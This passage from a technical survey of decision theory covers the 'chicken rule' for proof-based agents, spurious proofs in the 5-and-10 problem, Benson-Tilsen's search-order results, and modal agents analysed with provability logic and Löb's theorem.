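Nesov described the rule's history in the comments. People on a decision theory mailing list had been looking for conditions under which an agent without an oracle would find the intended proofs. Around April 2011, he stated the rule explicitly as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He wasn't sure whether anyone had published a proof using it. A few days before the December post, Slepnev told the group about a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

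Commenters suggested less drastic remedies, such as dropping the rule and having the agent choose the best action among those that PA doesn't refute. Nesov called this a kind of fatalism. If PA proves that the agent takes action 1, it also refutes every other action, so the agent takes action 1 whatever the consequences. The agent would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding what to do.

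Another suggestion was to assume every agent has a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev answered that the agent's copies would have to act at random together, which isn't realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If only one copy acts at random, the agent learns what happens when it and its copy act differently, but it needs to know what happens when they act the same way.

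### Doing without the oracle

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov traced the chicken rule back to the standard proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts. If such a program existed, one could write another that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite. Real programs don't have provability oracles, but an agent can do the same to any predictor it has the resources to simulate. Here, the predictor is the agent's own proof search.

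An ordinary program only needs to avoid finding a proof of what it does before it acts. Suppose the natural proofs have length at most L. Nesov's agent first examines all proofs up to some limit, and if one shows that it won't take an action, it takes that action. With a limit of L, it can't find a refutation of an action before it finds the natural proofs. To also rule out proofs of two different utilities for the same action, the limit must be slightly above 2L, because those two proofs can combine into a refutation about that long. The agent then has the same guarantee as the one with the oracle.

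But the programmer must know L, so Slepnev's "magic constant" is back. He removed it eleven days later in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, where the agent sets the limit itself, using the proofs that it has found. The agent works roughly like this:

    A():
      go through proofs in order of length until there is one statement
        "A()=a implies U()=u" for every action a
      let L be the length reached
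      if a proof of length at most 10^L proves "A()≠a" for some a, return a
      otherwise return the action with the highest u

In Slepnev's test case, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Suppose the agent finds a spurious proof of "A()=2 implies U()=0" and stops looking for utilities at length L. A proof has to include its conclusion, which here mentions U, so L is probably greater than the length of U's source code. For such a simple U, a limit of 10^L is easily enough to include the natural proof that action 2 yields 10. Together, the two proofs prove that the agent does not take action 2, and the combined proof is also well within the limit. The agent therefore returns 2, which means PA has proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, the agent never finds the spurious proof.

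Several readers thought the second search was a check on the first, and asked what use it was if it never found anything. The answer in the discussion is that spurious proofs are long because the code includes this search. Without it, "A()=2 implies U()=0" might well have a short proof, but when the search is included, a short proof in PA would contradict what the agent does.

### How far the second search has to go

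Another reader asked why the limit had to grow so fast, and whether L+1 would be enough. If a spurious proof of length L contains a refutation of the action, that refutation is shorter than L, so a search up to length L+1 will find it. One reply agreed that L+1 should work in practice, but said the larger limit was mostly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about.

The other reply was that a limit of L+1 permits two proofs of nearly the same length, such as L and L+10, that give different utilities for one action, with nothing to mark the shorter one as more natural. With a limit of 10^L, any proof of a different utility must be enormously longer, so the agent's first statement is easy to distinguish. The wide margin also has a more practical use, because a proof could reach a false-looking utility by a Löbian route that never states a refutation. A search to L+1 might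 miss this, but the wider search catches it once the limit covers the natural proof and the few lines that combine the two proofs.

This agent needs far too much computation to be practical. Even if U has only 50 symbols, the agent must examine proofs of up to about 10^50 symbols before it can choose between 5 and 10. Like the agent with the oracle, it shows what would be safe in principle.

The guarantee also depends on how the programmer writes the world program. Replacing U with another program that returns the same value may break the guarantee, because the natural proofs may then be longer. Slepnev accepted this because programs that return the same value needn't pose the same decision problem. He expected the agent to fail when a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one, but he hadn't found an example. Five days later, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs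 in UDT*, he described the world with a long computation in its second branch. If that computation is long enough, the natural proof is longer than 10^L and the safety argument fails. The agent might still choose correctly, because it would notice any spurious proof that contains a refutation.

In February 2023 a LessWrong writer reinvented the chicken rule without knowing about it. The writer started from Rosser's trick, a device from logic in which a sentence refers to whether its proof or its refutation comes first. The writer's agent looks for a proof of a utility for each action, and takes an action immediately if it finds a proof that it won't take it. If the shortest proof of a utility for some action has length n, PA can't prove in length n or less that the agent won't take that action. The writer suggested searching to something like n + 100 for more safety. This is close to the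 L+1 proposal, and it can miss two conflicting utilities whose combined proof is longer than the margin. The writer also offered a joke version for people, in which anyone who concludes outright that they won't jump into the lake has to jump. Nesov pointed out that the idea already had a name, and the writer added a note saying so.

### Sabotaged self-knowledge

By 2013 the rule was familiar enough to be named in the title of a LessWrong post, *A problem with "playing chicken with the universe" as an approach to UDT*. Benson-Tilsen, who studied the rule in 2014, wasn't fully satisfied with it either, mainly because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose. An agent that could predict itself might plan better, and a rule designed to prevent self-prediction looks like an ad hoc fix.

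Nesov's discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the loss look smaller. For two agents to cooperate, each needs to prove something like "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". The chicken rule makes "I cooperate" unprovable, but not the conditional. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for one simple kind of agent, the only safe choice is the chicken rule or an equivalent search order. He took this as "some small evidence" that an agent which knows everything its axioms imply may have to cripple its self-knowledge.

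Benson-Tilsen also asked whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would delete the rule. If the agent's proof system is sound, the rule never applies, so keeping it does no harm. But the agent can't prove that the system is sound. As far as it can tell, the rule might one day make it take a terrible action because of a faulty proof that it wouldn't. Yet if it deletes the rule, its successor may be vulnerable to spurious proofs. To weigh these dangers, the agent would have to prove things about a successor much like itself, and Benson-Tilsen left the question open.

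Agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements face a further difficulty. They evaluate an action by supposing that they take it, which makes no sense if the action has probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen thought this might raise the probability only to an infinitesimal (above zero but smaller than every positive fraction) in the best-known framework of the time, which Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed.

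### When the world gives the choice away

Facts other than the agent's own code can also reveal what it will do. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* starts from a 5-and-10 problem in which the agent pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose it. Anyone with access to its brain scans can then show, without following its reasoning, that it will choose the 5.

Facts like these can't be among the axioms of a chicken-playing agent, even if they are true. Suppose the agent's system contained both the scan and the link between image and choice. The agent would prove that it doesn't take the $10, and the rule would make it take the $10, so one of the axioms would be false. The lemmas assume a sound system, and no sound system for this agent can include evidence that settles its choice. A chicken-playing agent in the physical world would therefore have to ignore some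 true and relevant observations, which seems worse than not being able to predict itself.

Information about other agents can also harm an agent. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is much weaker than the agent, so the agent can simulate it to find out what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes then always brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. According to Slepnev, his agent without proof limits provably fails on this problem.

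Nesov proposed a second guard. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone. The agent spends up to M steps searching for a proof that the predictor expects one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. In that case the predictor would have proved a falsehood, so the search finds nothing if the predictor is sound. The agent therefore cannot prove in M steps that the predictor expects one-boxing, but it might still prove "if I take one box, the predictor expects it", and act on that. M has to be small because the agent must act before it has time to simulate the predictor.

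Dai asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way, and called this a potentially "show-stopping problem". Nesov answered that he wasn't proposing a complete algorithm. He suggested that an agent might need to make as many facts as possible unpredictable on their own but predictable once one assumes an action, and that this may be what it means to control them. One open problem he listed was to prove that the agent and the predictor both choose one box.

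### Actions with no provable utility

The oracle agent gives up if PA assigns no utility to one of its actions, and Slepnev said it is easy to write a world where this happens. He hoped that the worlds where the agent finds a utility for every action would roughly match the "fair" problems, in which only the agent's action determines what it receives, but he admitted that he had no strong argument for this. Games between players with different programs or payoffs often cause trouble because the agent may be unable to prove what its opponent does.

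A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* described a simple world that defeats the agent. Action 2 yields a utility of 1. Action 1 yields 10 if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 and 5 otherwise, so it is better either way. Goodstein sequences are sequences of whole numbers that follow a simple rule. All of them reach 0, but PA can't prove it.

Suppose the agent with the oracle faces this world and checks action 1 first. PA can't prove that action 1 brings 5, because the agent would then take it and receive 10. Nor can PA prove that it brings 10, because PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, the chicken rule would make the agent take action 1, and some Goodstein sequence would never reach 0, so the action would bring 5. The agent therefore finds no utility for action 1 and gives up, although PA can easily prove that action 1 brings at least 5. A version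 that looked for lower bounds, like the one in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, could use that proof.

One commenter proposed assigning a utility of 0 to any action with no provable utility. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work, but he was reluctant to call its choices optimal. The zero point of a utility scale is also arbitrary. If you subtract 100 from every payoff, the decision problem stays the same, but an action of unknown value now looks better than one that certainly brings −95.

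### Misleading proofs that the rule lets through

A reader of the post about the agent without proof limits asked whether there are spurious proofs that don't first prove that the agent won't take some action. In Eisenstat's world, action 1 brings 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action brings 5. There is a misleading proof of this kind in that world, and the chicken rule doesn't stop it.

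Suppose PA proves that action 1 brings 0, and suppose that an oracle agent which checks action 1 first takes it anyway. It can't have preferred 0 to 5. If it had found some other utility for either action, PA would prove two values for that action and so refute it, and the chicken rule would apply. Since the agent took action 1, PA must have refuted action 1. As with Lemma 2, a refutation of the action that the agent checks first makes PA inconsistent, and in that case action 1 does bring 0. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that action 1 brings 0. The agent takes action 2 and receives 5.

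## Agents that know the order of their own search

The chicken rule is an extra instruction that an agent follows before it compares utilities. In 2014, Benson-Tilsen showed that a well-chosen search order can replace this rule. He also argued that, for one simple kind of agent, no other order guarantees the best action. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced his paper, the paper's main result is a method for predicting what such agents do.

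### The model

His derivation for the agent that takes $5 had two doubtful steps, both from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". The model removes the doubt by giving the agent a provability oracle and a fixed list of questions. For each action, the programmer puts the possible utilities in some order, and the agent asks about them one at a time:

    A():
      for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order fixed for a:
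          if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
            record u for a, and go on to the next action
      return the action with the highest recorded utility

If two actions tie, the agent takes the one with the higher number. The programmer chooses the order of the questions put to the oracle, and proof length makes no difference because the oracle only determines whether a proof exists. This order is part of the agent's code, so proofs in PA can use it.

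The model also assumes that utility depends only on which action the agent takes, so any two agents that take the same action receive the same utility. The second assumption is that the world is transparent, meaning that PA proves the true action-utility statement for every action. In the 5-and-10 problem, for example, PA proves that taking the $5 gives utility 5 and that taking the $10 gives utility 10. Transparency guarantees that the agent finishes even if the list of possible utilities is infinite, because it gets a yes at the true value if not before.

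For each action, let u be its true value, meaning what U returns if the agent takes that action, and let f be the first value the agent tries for it.

### The agent records either f or u

Whatever the rest of the order looks like, the agent never records a third value. The proof is short:

1. PA proves that the action brings u, so the agent stops at u at the latest.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other value v. Then PA proves both that the action brings v and that it brings u. These can't both hold if the agent takes the action, so PA proves that it doesn't take it.
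3. PA therefore proves every statement that begins by supposing the action, including the one that ends in f.
4. The agent asks about f before anything else, so it stopped there, and v is f.

The agent records f for an action if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and u otherwise. PA can prove this lemma about any given action, so the arguments below, which have to work inside PA, can use it.

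### The $5 and the $10

Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. It will record 5 for the $5 in any case, because f and u are both 5. Let P be the statement "A()≠10", meaning that the agent doesn't take the $10. For the $10, the agent will record 0 if PA proves P and 10 otherwise.

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent records 0 for the $10.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5, so P is true.
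3. PA can follow these two steps from the code, so it proves "□P implies P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. The agent therefore records 0 for the $10 and takes the $5.

Suppose the agent tries 10 first for both bills, and 10 is the highest possible utility. It records 10 for the $10 in any case. For the $5 it records 5 or 10, so at worst the two tie, and the $10 wins the tie if it has the higher number.

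The agent takes the $10 even if ties go to the $5. It could record 10 for the $5 only if PA had proved that it won't take the $5. But the tie would then make it take the $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, the agent records 5 for the $5 and takes the $10.

If the list of possible utilities includes some other numbers, the programmer has more orders to choose from. In this table ties go to the $10:

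| First value tried for the $5 | First value tried for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 and the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 and 0 | $5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 and 1 | $5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 10 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | $10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 and 10 | $10 |

The agent takes the $5 only if the first value for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first value for the $5. In the third row, the agent still finds a spurious proof that taking the $5 yields only 1, but this does no harm because the $5 is the worse choice.

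The fourth row has a spurious proof in the other direction. PA can prove that the agent takes the $10, so it can also prove that taking the $5 would bring 10. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Slepnev (cousin_it) claimed that his agent's spurious statements were unprovable. Fallenstein pointed out a case of this kind in the comments and corrected the claim to say that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious statements. Slepnev agreed, and orthonormal remarked that only the "malignant" ones need to be eliminated.

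### Which action the agent takes

Benson-Tilsen defines two terms for cases with more than two actions. I ignore ties, which his tie-break rule settles. One action dominates another if its f and its u are both higher than the other's f. So if the agent records f for the dominated action, the dominating action looks better whether the agent records its f or its u. An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true value and no action with a lower true value dominates it.

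In the first row of the table, the $5 dominates the $10, because both values for the $5 are 5 and the first value for the $10 is 0. The $5 is therefore safe, while the $10 is unsafe because a worse action dominates it.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and the agent takes it. To prove this, let a be the action the agent takes. PA is sound, so it doesn't prove "A()≠a", and the agent records the true value of a.

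Suppose first that some worse action b dominates a. If PA proved "A()≠a", the agent would record f for a. Both of b's values are higher than f, so the agent wouldn't take a. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A()≠a". But "A()≠a" is false, so no worse action dominates a.

Next, let b be an action with a higher true value than a. The agent preferred a, so it must have recorded b's first value instead of its true value, and that first value must be lower than a's true value. PA can prove that the agent records this value for b, because the oracle's yes corresponds to an actual proof. Suppose a's first value were lower than b's. If PA proved "A()≠a", the agent would compare the two first values and prefer b. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it would again prove the falsehood "A()≠a". So both of a's values are higher than b's first value, and a dominates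 b.

This shows that a is safe. No other action can be safe, because in any pair of actions at least one is unsafe. If the worse action dominates the better one, the better one is unsafe. Otherwise, the worse one is unsafe.

We can therefore predict the agent's choice without running any proof search, by going through the actions once and comparing each with the current winner. The better of the two actions wins unless the worse one dominates it. Suppose there is also a $20 bill on the table, and the agent first tries 5 for the $5, 8 for the $10 and 6 for the $20. The $10 beats the $5, because the $5 is worth less than 8 and so doesn't dominate it. The $10 then dominates the $20, because 8 and 10 are both more than 6, so the agent takes the $10.

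### Trying the highest values first

A programmer who knew the true values could choose from many orders that work. In the 5-and-10 problem, it is enough to start the search at a utility of 5 or higher for taking the $10. But that programmer wouldn't need the agent, so Benson-Tilsen asks which orders work whatever the true values are. He concludes that the first value for every action must be at least as high as any possible utility.

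Lower first values are dangerous. Let b be the action with the lowest first value, and suppose some possible utility y is higher than that value. Another action might have y as its true value. That action's first value is at least as high as b's, so it dominates b (assuming any tie goes its way). The agent then never takes b, however much utility b would bring.

The last step assumes that b could bring more than y. If there is a highest possible utility, this can fail, and the corollary as Benson-Tilsen states it has small exceptions. Suppose the only possible utilities are 0 and 10, there are two actions, and ties go to action 2. An agent that tries 10 first for action 1 and 0 first for action 2 always gets the better outcome:

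- If action 2 is better, an agent that took action 1 would have recorded 0 for it. Action 2 would have at least tied, and won.
- If action 1 is better, the agent records 10 for it in any case. An agent that took action 2 would have recorded 0 for that, so it would have preferred action 1.

These exceptions depend on the tie-break rule. They don't arise if utilities can be arbitrarily large, but then the agent has no highest number to try first. Benson-Tilsen solves this by having the agent start with a formal symbol, ∞, that ranks above every number.

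No action brings ∞, so PA can prove "A()=a implies U()=∞" only by proving that the agent doesn't take a. The agent's first question about each action therefore amounts to asking whether PA refutes that action. If the answer is ever yes, the agent records ∞ and takes an action that PA proves it won't take. The chicken rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* prescribes the same behavior. As with that rule, if PA is sound, the oracle never answers yes for ∞, and the agent records the true value of every action.

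Other people had noticed that an agent can play chicken without an explicit instruction. Demski, commenting on the same post as Fallenstein, explained that an agent which proves it won't take an action can then prove arbitrarily good outcomes for that action, "so, it will want to take that action". Fallenstein told Slepnev that the idea had come through Will Sawin, who had apparently credited Slepnev with it. Later, in a discussion under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev told a reader that the chicken rule "isn't needed". The agent doesn't need the explicit instruction, but it still has to respond to a proof that it won't take some action by taking that action.

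Best-first search also has a simpler justification, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives for a related agent. If an agent goes through outcomes from best to worst, and acts on the first proof that some action leads to the outcome it is considering, it gets the best outcome it can prove it can get.

The protection works only if the searcher is deciding its own action. Suppose it uses the same best-first search to judge a different program, B, which always returns "low", and that "high" would bring 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. PA proves that B doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if B returns "medium", the payoff is 3. It proves the same about "high". The searcher may then recommend "medium". B returns "low" whatever the searcher recommends, so the proof that B doesn't return "medium" has a true conclusion, and PA's soundness doesn't rule it out.

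### How much the assumptions matter

The oracle makes the agent logically omniscient, at least about the questions it asks, because the agent gets a yes whenever PA proves the statement. An ordinary searcher can run out of time before it reaches a proof, and it may be unable to work out which proof it would reach first. The theorem doesn't predict what such an agent does. Benson-Tilsen regards this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how an agent can reason without already knowing every consequence of its beliefs.

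Transparency excludes some quite simple worlds, such as the one with the Goodstein sequences, where PA can't prove the true utility of the better action from the text of U. If the list of possible utilities were infinite, the agent might keep making queries forever.

If only the action matters, as assumed, an agent could imagine some other program in its place, prove what that program would receive for each action, and get the right answers without reasoning about itself. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this objection to self-referential statements in the paper. He keeps them because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction, and such agents have to work out what follows from their own output.

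This seems a fair reason to study the model, but it means that the theorem is about worlds in which the agent takes a needlessly risky approach, and shows that the approach is risky even in those worlds.

The fixed order is the easiest assumption to drop, and Benson-Tilsen later dropped it.

### The uniqueness result

In a later forum note, which he says makes the paper obsolete, Benson-Tilsen considers any program that chooses from a finite list of actions and gets information about the world only from an oracle. The program can query the oracle on whether PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u", for any a and u. It can make these queries in any order, base later queries on earlier answers, and use the answers in any way.

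He keeps the assumption of transparency, so there are only two things that the oracle can reveal about an action. Either it says yes to one utility only, the true one, or PA refutes the action and the oracle says yes to every utility. He also requires the program to halt on every combination of such answers, including combinations that never occur. One can then find out what it does in this way:

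1. Imagine that the oracle says yes to everything about every action, and see which action the program would take.
2. Change the imagined answers about that action so that they give its true utility, and see which action the program would take now.
3. Repeat until the program picks an action that it has already picked. That is the action it really takes.

Consider again the agent in the 5-and-10 problem that tries utility 5 first for the $5 and utility 0 first for the $10. If the oracle answers yes to everything, the agent records those utilities and picks the $5. Giving it the true utility of the $5 changes nothing, so it picks the $5 again and the procedure ends. An agent with the chicken rule might also pick the $5 at first, because the oracle seems to show that it won't. Once it has the true utility of the $5, it picks the $10, because the oracle still seems to show that it won't pick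 that. It then has both true utilities, picks the $10 again, and stops.

The procedure works because of Löb's theorem. In the first case, suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The oracle's answers then match one of the two combinations just considered, and the agent picks the $5 in both. So PA proves that if PA proves the agent doesn't take the $10, then the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10.

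The uniqueness result follows if utilities can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the procedure ends before the program has picked every action. Then PA refutes some action that the program never picked, and the procedure never used that action's true utility. If that action instead brought more utility than any other, the procedure would run exactly as before, so the program still wouldn't take the action and would miss the best outcome.

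In a simple world, U just looks up the utility of each action in a table. A program that gets the best outcome in every simple world must therefore be willing to take each action when the oracle refutes it. Once it has all the true utilities, it must take the action with the highest one. Benson-Tilsen concludes that UDT with the chicken rule is the only such program, apart from the order in which it checks the actions. That order may vary, but only in response to the utilities of actions already checked.

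He thought the requirement to halt might be too strict, because a program could run forever on some imagined combination of answers and still do well if that combination never occurs. The result applies only to programs restricted to the oracle, since a program that reads the table directly can pick the highest number without playing chicken.

Benson-Tilsen did not give agents free access to the code of U because it could lead them to conclusions he called delusional. In his example, two agents use UDT. The first considers which strategy would be best for UDT to follow, and decides that any UDT agent in the second agent's position should hand over all its resources.

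Assuming transparency doesn't weaken the uniqueness claim, because an agent that fails in easy worlds is already not optimal. But the assumption means the method can't predict what happens when several agents interact, which Benson-Tilsen considered the most interesting case. If another agent also relies on an oracle for PA, PA can't rule out that this oracle answers yes to every question, as it would if PA were inconsistent. PA may then be unable to prove what the other agent does, or what any action would lead to.

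## Agents written in the logic of provability

An agent with a provability oracle only asks which statements are provable and chooses an action based on the answers. One can therefore write the agent as a formula instead of a program, with a □ for each question, and work out what it does in a few lines.

### Programs as formulas

The formulas belong to provability logic, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have studied since the early 1970s. The logic has "and", "or", "not", "implies" and □, but no numbers and no way to mention the length of a proof. Its characteristic axiom is "□(□P implies P) implies □P", which is Löb's theorem written as a formula. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, the logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement you can get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic, so a calculation in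 the logic is also a result about PA.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let F be the statement "the agent takes the $5". The agent takes exactly one bill, so "not F" means it takes the $10. "The agent gets 5" is then equivalent to F, "the agent gets 10" is equivalent to "not F", and "the agent gets 0" is false.

Agent one takes the $5 if it is provable that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0, and otherwise takes the $10. This is close to the agent in *Embedded Agency*, without the time limit. "F implies F" is trivially true, and "not F implies something false" is equivalent to F, so the whole statement that agent one asks about reduces to F:

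    F is equivalent to □F

Agent two asks whether the $5 provably yields 10, and takes the $5 if so. If not, it asks the same question about the $10. "F implies not F" is equivalent to "not F", so the first question is whether "not F" is provable. The second question always gets a yes, because "not F implies not F" is trivial. Agent two therefore takes the $5 only if the first answer is yes:

    F is equivalent to □(not F)

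### Why these definitions have one solution

Both lines define F in terms of itself, which doesn't always work. Such an equation may have no solution, as with "F is equivalent to not-F", or every statement may solve it, as with "F is equivalent to F". If every mention of F on the right is inside a □, the fixed point theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution that doesn't contain F. A program can find this solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. The theorem also applies to several such equations at once. Uniqueness extends to statements of arithmetic, so we can use the solution to work out what the original program returns.

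Decision problems usually meet this condition. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* points out that a world program can run the agent, but the agent can't run the world that contains it and has to reason about that world through proofs. The world's formulas may refer to the action anywhere, but the agent's formulas may refer to the world only inside a □. If you substitute the world's formulas into the agent's, every reference to the action ends up inside a □.

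### Computing the answer level by level

To find the solution, compute whether F is true at level 0, then at level 1, and so on, using one rule:

*□P is true at a level if P is true at all lower levels.*

There are no levels below 0, so everything counts as provable there, even a contradiction. The lower levels completely determine the answers at each later level, so the solution is unique.

| Level | Agent one takes | Is it provable that the $5 yields 10? | Agent two takes |
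|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | yes, like everything else | $5 |
| 1 | $5 | no, because at level 0 it yielded 5 | $10 |
| 2 and above | $5 | no, for the same reason | $10 |

At level 1, agent one checks level 0, where it took the $5 and got 5. Because it didn't take the $10 there, "if it takes the $10, it gets 0" is vacuously true. Its misleading statement therefore counts as provable, and it takes the $5 again. The same happens at every later level.

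Level 0 describes what would follow if PA were inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but proves that it isn't. PA can't rule out any of these suppositions, though all of them are false. The truth value of a formula with no propositional variables stops changing after finitely many levels, and the value it settles on is the formula's actual truth value. PA proves the formula only if it is true at every level.

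So agent one takes the $5, and PA proves that it does. Agent two takes the $10, but PA can't prove this, because the agent takes the $5 at level 0. The solution to its equation is "F is equivalent to □(a contradiction)", so it takes the $5 if and only if PA is inconsistent. If agent two checked the $10 first, as the agent in *From halting oracles to modal logic* does with its better action, it would take the $10 at every level and PA could prove it.

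### Refuting the refutation

The agents would respond differently to a proof that they won't take some action. If agent one found a proof that it won't take the $10, it would take the $5 and so make the proof's conclusion true, as in the earlier derivations from Löb's theorem.

If agent two had a proof that it won't take the $5, it would find that taking the $5 provably yields 10. The $5 would then look like an excellent choice, so the agent would take it, contradicting the proof. Agent two therefore plays chicken without being explicitly instructed to, like Benson-Tilsen's agent that tries the highest values first.

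Slepnev described an even simpler version in his post on modal fixed points. An action statement A is true if "A implies O" is provable, and false otherwise, where O is the outcome the agent wants. He gives four cases:

| The outcome O | The action A | Does the agent get O? |
|---|---|---|
| always true | true | yes |
| always false | true only if PA is inconsistent | no |
| the same as A | true | yes |
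| the opposite of A | true only if PA is inconsistent | yes |

The agent gets O whenever it can. The last case is agent two's first question, where A is taking the $5 and O is getting 10.

For more actions and outcomes, cousin_it has the agent collect every provable statement of the form "this action implies that outcome", and choose the action paired with the best outcome. This is the exhaustive agent of 2010 with an oracle instead of a length limit, and with a finite list of outcomes so that it can ask about all of them. (His post and Fallenstein's tutorial both date from 2014, although the forum lists them under later years.)

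In the comments, Slepnev noticed that the chicken rule was gone and said he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the oracle agent of 2011 looks for only one utility per action. The modal agent considers every provable outcome, so a spurious proof that an action has low utility can't prevent it from finding a better provable outcome.

### What happens at the low levels

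The level calculation also shows how the modal agent judges an action it doesn't take. In the 5-and-10 problem with the $5 first, agent two takes the $5 only at level 0. Everything PA can prove about taking the $5 therefore comes from supposing that PA is inconsistent. This causes no error in this problem, because taking the $5 yields 5 at level 0 too.

Fallenstein constructed a world where it does harm. The $5 bill yields 5 as usual. The $10 bill yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. PA is sound, so an agent that takes the $10 gets 10. The modal agent checks the outcomes in the order 10, 5, 0, and for each outcome it considers the $10 bill first.

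- At level 0 everything is provable, so the agent takes the $10. But "the agent won't take the $10" is also provable, so it gets 0.
- At level 1 "the $10 yields 10" is no longer provable. "The $5 yields 10" is, because the agent didn't take the $5 at level 0, so it takes the $5 and gets 5.
- From level 2 on, neither bill provably yields 10. The $5 provably yields 5, and the agent takes it.

The agent takes the $10 only at level 0, where doing so yields 0, so PA proves that taking the $10 yields 0. As in Eisenstat's counterexample, this statement is misleading, but it doesn't depend on a proof that the agent won't take the $10. Fallenstein found this troubling because exactly one outcome is provable for each action, so the agent has no sign that its information is misleading.

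One advantage of the modal version is that a computer can do these calculations. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding what the logic proves is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are probably very slow. But a program by Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff was fast enough for their examples of agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) continues the search for better procedures.

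In 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended that program to modal UDT and tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. They thought they had already proved what the agent does, but the program gave a different answer, and they found a mistake in their proof. The agent falls back on whatever default action its programmer gave it. If it asks about one-boxing first, the levels show why:

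| Level | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | 1,000 |
| 3 | one box | 0 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different utilities, so no statement that an action yields a particular utility is provable. The agent then takes its default action, and the opaque box is empty either way.

### "Evil" decision problems

The LessWrong user drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, meaning one where only the agent's action matters. Fallenstein turned this into a theorem about modal agents.

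Choose a modal agent T, and let the world work out what T would do in this very problem:

    U():
      if A() = the action that T takes here, return 5
      otherwise return 10

The definition is circular, but the fixed point theorem guarantees that T's action is well defined. The problem is fair because U compares only actions. Although the problem refers to T, any agent that makes the same choice as T gets the same outcome.

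T is agent two with actions 1 and 2. If neither action provably yields a utility of 10, T checks whether either provably yields 5. When T itself plays, its action always matches, so it gets 5 at every level.

1. At level 0 everything is provable, so T takes action 1.
2. At level 1, "action 1 yields 10" fails because of what happened at level 0. "Action 2 yields 10" is vacuously true there, so T takes action 2.
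3. From level 2 on, T has already taken both actions and got 5 each time. Neither provably yields 10, so T takes action 1, which provably yields 5.

T therefore takes action 1 and gets 5, while a program that always returns 2 gets 10. The same construction works against any modal agent with at least two actions and two outcomes, so no modal agent does best on every fair problem.

T may not have made a mistake. Fallenstein distinguishes what a different agent in T's place could have received from what T would have received if it had acted differently. A different agent could have received 10, but if T had returned 2, the world would have predicted 2 and T would have received 5, so no spurious proof has misled T about its own prospects.

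T can't learn from PA which action the world will penalise, because T's choice at level 1 differs from its real one. The problem is therefore not transparent in the sense of Benson-Tilsen's theorem. Adding the single true axiom "PA does not prove its own inconsistency" changes this. The axiom is false at levels 0 and 1 and true from level 2 on, so PA with this axiom proves that T takes action 1. An agent that works like T but uses the stronger system takes action 2 and gets 10.

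Fallenstein proved more generally that for every provably fair modal problem, there is a true axiom that lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent can get. The proof used an axiom that lists the true outcome of each action, which is close to giving the agent the answer. A later comment noted that a strong enough consistency axiom would also work, since every modal formula without propositional variables has a fixed truth value above some level. This result is better because the programmer doesn't need to know anything about the payoffs. But no single axiom works for every such problem, because the agent strengthened by that axiom has its own evil problem.

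One commenter dismissed a related problem as a computational question chosen to be slightly too hard for the agent. That description fits T, which can't prove a fact that a slightly stronger agent could. But it doesn't account for the program that always returns 2, which proves even less than T and wins by luck.

### Proofs of limited length

Real programs can't ask an oracle, and □ puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for a whole family of statements p(k), one for each number k. In outline:

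*Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.*

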